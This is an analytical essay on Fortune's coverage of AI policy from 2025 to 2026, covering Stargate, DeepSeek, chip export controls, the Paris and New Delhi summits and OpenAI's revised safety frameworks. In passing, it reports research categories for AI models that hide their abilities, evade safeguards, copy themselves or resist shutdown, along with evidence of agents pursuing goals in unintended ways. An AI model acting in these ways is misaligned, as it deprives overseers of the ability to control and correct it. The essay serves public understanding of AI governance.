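Goldman wrote in *OpenAI’s Stargate may be tech’s biggest gamble ever* (2025) that nobody knew how to make money from AI on Stargate's scale. She compared the plan with cloud computing, on which technology companies had also spent tens of billions of dollars, but over more than a decade and with a clear business case. OpenAI said Stargate was critical to developing AGI, a term that people in the field did not agree on how to define.

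Altman and Trump both presented the project as a way to keep the United States ahead of China. Goldman partly accepted this, writing that the country could be in danger if China had the most advanced AI. She also quoted a good objection from Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. He expected China to have its own superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, no more than a year after the United States, unless there was a war. A one-year lead would be of little use to the United States without a plan for what happens when China catches up.

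Goldman gave one sentence to Yoshua Bengio's fear that AI could threaten humanity. She gave more space to Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. He objected that so much money would concentrate power among the richest, while problems that technology could already solve would be neglected. Goldman herself concluded that the public was unprepared for the risks and had no choice about taking them.

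On 27 January, Nvidia's share price fell sharply because DeepSeek had given away a model that rivalled OpenAI's best. In *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, Goldman (2025) asked what this meant for companies that sell access to their models. The analyst Patrick Moorhead thought that open models were outmanoeuvring OpenAI and Anthropic. Daniel Newman, whom Goldman had quoted on OpenAI's troubles the year before, doubted that the industry would suddenly need only a few hundred chips to train a frontier model. Nobody in the article discusses whether publishing such a capable model is dangerous, although that was a large part of the 2023 dispute over open models. Kahn covered the security problems in Fortune's *Eye on AI* on 4 February.

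DeepSeek also reopened the argument over US controls on chip exports. In 2022, the United States barred Nvidia from selling its most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that complied with the rules, and DeepSeek bought many of them before the Biden administration banned those too. Some observers took DeepSeek's success as evidence that the controls did not work. Two weeks earlier, Goldman (2025) had covered Nvidia's attack on a further set of rules in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden’s last-minute export controls on AI chips*.

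Helen Toner, who had voted to fire Altman in 2023 as an OpenAI board member, feared that Nvidia would now persuade Trump to lift the controls. She told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*, that this would be a "huge victory" for China. Toner had mixed feelings about the controls, which had alerted China to the strategic importance of chips and given suppliers around the world a reason to avoid American components. But this harm had already been done, so she thought the United States should keep the controls and enforce them properly. Her argument works as long as lifting the controls would not undo the harm, and China was unlikely to forget how important chips were. Dario Amodei took a firmer position in an essay published the same day, arguing that companies in democracies must have better models than China's.

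Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI, was the most hopeful of Goldman's sources. In Goldman's interview, *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI* (2025), he argued that new technologies take away some of people's power to act but give them more in return. Cars, for example, made it harder to ride a horse down the street but let people travel much further. He admitted that the transition to AI would be painful, and Goldman pressed him on whether society could decide how much pain to accept. Hoffman said he had never seen that happen, because people have a right to build products and others have a right to adopt them. He allowed that cigarettes and opioids were harder cases, and they are awkward for his argument because governments have restricted both.

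Goldman also asked Hoffman about the safety question missing from her DeepSeek article. He thought open models helped researchers, but he worried that terrorists, criminals or rogue states might retrain them. He said there was no testing data yet to resolve the question. Like Amodei, Trump and Altman, he wanted the United States to stay ahead. None of the four articles mentions the summit about to open in Paris.

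### Kahn's report from the summit

Kahn had already written a newsletter on 14 January about lawmakers who had stopped worrying about existential risk and embraced AI's economic potential. In Paris, he found what he called an AI festival, with corporate side events and a late-night dance party at the French foreign ministry. Kahn (2025) reported in *The Paris AI Action Summit was a fork in the road* that safety, the main subject at Bletchley, was now a small part of the discussions on "Trust in AI", one of the summit's five tracks.

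Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy for the summit, dismissed concerns about existential risk as "science fiction" in her opening address. Kahn objected that there was growing evidence of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, pursuing their assigned goals in ways people never intended. This evidence makes "science fiction" a poor description of the worry about losing control of AI, though it does not show that AI will cause human extinction.

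Macron urged everyone to move "faster and faster" and announced €109 billion of AI investment in France. The European Union added a €200 billion plan. These sums overshadowed everything else the summit produced, including a foundation for public-interest AI that started with $400 million.

Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the Trump administration would keep American AI the "gold standard", avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias and consult workers. He said the administration believed AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. He also warned other countries against partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology, which Kahn took to mean China. Vance accused companies that called for regulation of attempting regulatory capture, while Google's chief executive sat behind him and Altman and Amodei were in the audience. The charge fitted OpenAI less well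 by May, when Goldman reported in Fortune that Altman was urging lawmakers against rules that could "slow down" the United States in its race with China.

### What the Paris statement contains

Kahn's claim that safety "didn't make an appearance" in the summit's final statement is too strong. The second of six priorities in the text released by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) is to ensure that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Business Standard quotes a passage that repeats the last three adjectives.

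Kahn's complaint that the statement offered no clear path to future meetings on AI risks was better founded. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives in a list, and a government could sign without promising to test any models. Before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January and reported that it barely mentioned AI risks and that the United States looked unlikely to sign.

Kahn blamed the American refusal on words such as "diversity", "inclusive" and "sustainable", which were bound to put off the Trump administration. The lack of detail on safety had little to do with it. He thought Britain had stayed out largely to avoid antagonising Washington, but he wrote "apparently" and quoted no British official on the decision. China and about 60 other countries signed. Hugging Face was the only company that did, although executives from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic attended.

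### The argument over the wider agenda

France had a good case for widening the agenda. AI will affect workers, schools and public services in every country, but most countries have no frontier AI company to inspect or restrain. The statement's other priorities include wider access to AI, less market concentration, better jobs and lower environmental costs. Matt Clifford, a British government adviser who had helped plan Bletchley, praised the French for the broader agenda. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that Australia's government defended the statement on similar grounds, saying that AI governance needed an inclusive approach involving many kinds of organisation.

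One panel that Kahn attended shows what the broader agenda could add. Gilbert Houngbo of the International Labour Organization and Christy Hoffman of the union federation UNI Global wanted workers to have a say in how employers use AI, and insisted that they were not trying to block it. Guillaume Faury, the chief executive of Airbus, answered that companies negotiate labour contracts only every several years, while AI changes so fast that managers can barely predict the next few months. This is a real difficulty that testing AI for biological weapons risks would not solve.

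But the wider agenda didn't produce many firm promises either. A new coalition on sustainable AI had no clear targets, which disappointed climate campaigners. Union leaders complained that there were no concrete steps to involve workers.

The safety researchers objected mainly that leaders in Paris were talking about going faster when AI models had become far more capable since Bletchley and, in their view, riskier. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, called the omission of safety steps "a recipe for disaster". His institute urged countries not to sign, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Some safety experts told Kahn that international agreement might now have to wait for a "freak out moment", in which AI agents caused harm or showed how easily they could.

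Amodei was also disappointed. Kahn wrote that Amodei "hinted" at this, but in the full statement, published by Anthropic, he openly called the summit a "missed opportunity" that the next one should not repeat. He wanted future summits to concentrate on keeping democracies in the lead in AI, its risks, and the economic upheaval it might cause. He therefore agreed with Vance about competition and with the unions that jobs deserved attention. Keeping the lead may conflict with reducing the risks, because a company or country that slows down for safety could fall behind.

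### Goldman on the turn to security

Goldman's one known comment on the Paris summit came a week after it closed, in *AI security risks are in the spotlight* (Goldman, 2025), an issue of Eye on AI. She described a "sudden, massive pivot" from AI safety to AI security. By safety she meant mainly broad, long-term and often theoretical dangers, such as losing control of AI. Security means protecting models from people who try to steal them or trick them into misbehaving.

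Her evidence included the departure of the head of the American AI safety institute, the summit's new name, a French institute to "assess and secure AI" and Vance's promise to protect American AI and chips from theft. She wrote that Vance had focused squarely on national security. Kahn's fuller account doesn't really support that, since most of Vance's aims concerned growth, regulation and jobs. Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute on 14 February was a better example, but Goldman mentioned only the institute's launch under its old name.

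The rest of her essay is about why security is difficult. Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at the hacker conference Def Con, had called red teaming "B.S." in a report on the conference. He argued that a small team of testers, even at a large company, will always miss some way of using a model. He wanted companies and outside hackers to share the flaws they find, as they have long done for ordinary software. His criticism also applies to the tests that companies promised in Seoul, which could miss a dangerous ability.

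Goldman continued to write about security at Fortune. In April 2026, she wrote about a meeting in Washington on AI security standards, where the hope was that common guidance would let organisations "move fast without losing control" (Goldman, 2026).

### OpenAI's revised safety framework

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published the first revision of its Preparedness Framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would no longer test models before release for the ability to persuade or manipulate people, an ability that might help swing an election or spread propaganda. OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and monitor for violations after release.

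The best defence in the article comes from a safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to comment. He said that persuasion was hard to test in advance and a more ambiguous danger than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. Goldman and Kahn illustrated the ambiguity with research from Cornell and MIT, which had found that chatbots were good at getting people to question conspiracy theories. Presumably the same skill could also be used to spread them.

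The weakness of OpenAI's approach is that monitoring starts only after release, when some harm may already have happened. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutions, said persuasion might be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, founder of a group that fights AI-manipulated content, wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue.

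OpenAI broadened the framework in other respects, adding research categories for models that hide their abilities, evade safeguards, copy themselves or resist being shut down, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Bouverot had called dangers of this kind science fiction in her speech two months earlier, but OpenAI was now paying more attention to them and less to election propaganda.

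OpenAI had previously said that it would not release a model above "medium" risk, but now it would consider releasing a "high risk" one with suitable safeguards. This is less of a retreat than it sounds, because "High" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes what a model can do, and the company promises not to release such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The Seoul commitments allow much the same. The value of OpenAI's promise depends on how the company judges "sufficiently".

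The clause about competitors is more worrying. OpenAI wrote that it might "adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had released something similar, a claim that goes further than the sentence they quote. Even on the narrower reading, the least careful company could lower the standard for the others. Gary Marcus and Tegmark warned of a race to the bottom.

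Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose. But he was glad that OpenAI had updated the framework at all. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology criticised a different gap. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Because OpenAI decides which of its models count as frontier AI, it can also decide which ones it has to report on.

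### New Delhi and the frameworks in 2026

India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. This time the United States joined China among the 88 countries and international organisations that endorsed the summit's declaration, the New Delhi Declaration, which is also non-binding. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune, in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that the meeting often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years.

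AI companies voluntarily promised there to publish anonymous data on how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effect on jobs, and to test their models better in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect. The first promise is close to Amodei's request after Paris that governments track AI's economic effects. Neither promise deals with the risk of losing control of AI. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that delegates had discussed such dangers in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever" but that the official outcome left these dangers out. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI and encouraged other countries to build on American technology.

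There is no known report by Goldman on the New Delhi summit. During the summit, her 17 and 19 February issues of Fortune's *Eye on AI* were about OpenAI's recruitment for AI agents and the idea of powering AI from space.

Company frameworks now have some legal force. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, used alongside its Preparedness Framework, describes how the company meets its obligations under a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers severe harms, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

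Harmful manipulation, including election interference, is back on the list of risks, along with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI has defined three tiers of ability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It still thinks monitoring after release may work better against manipulation than testing beforehand.
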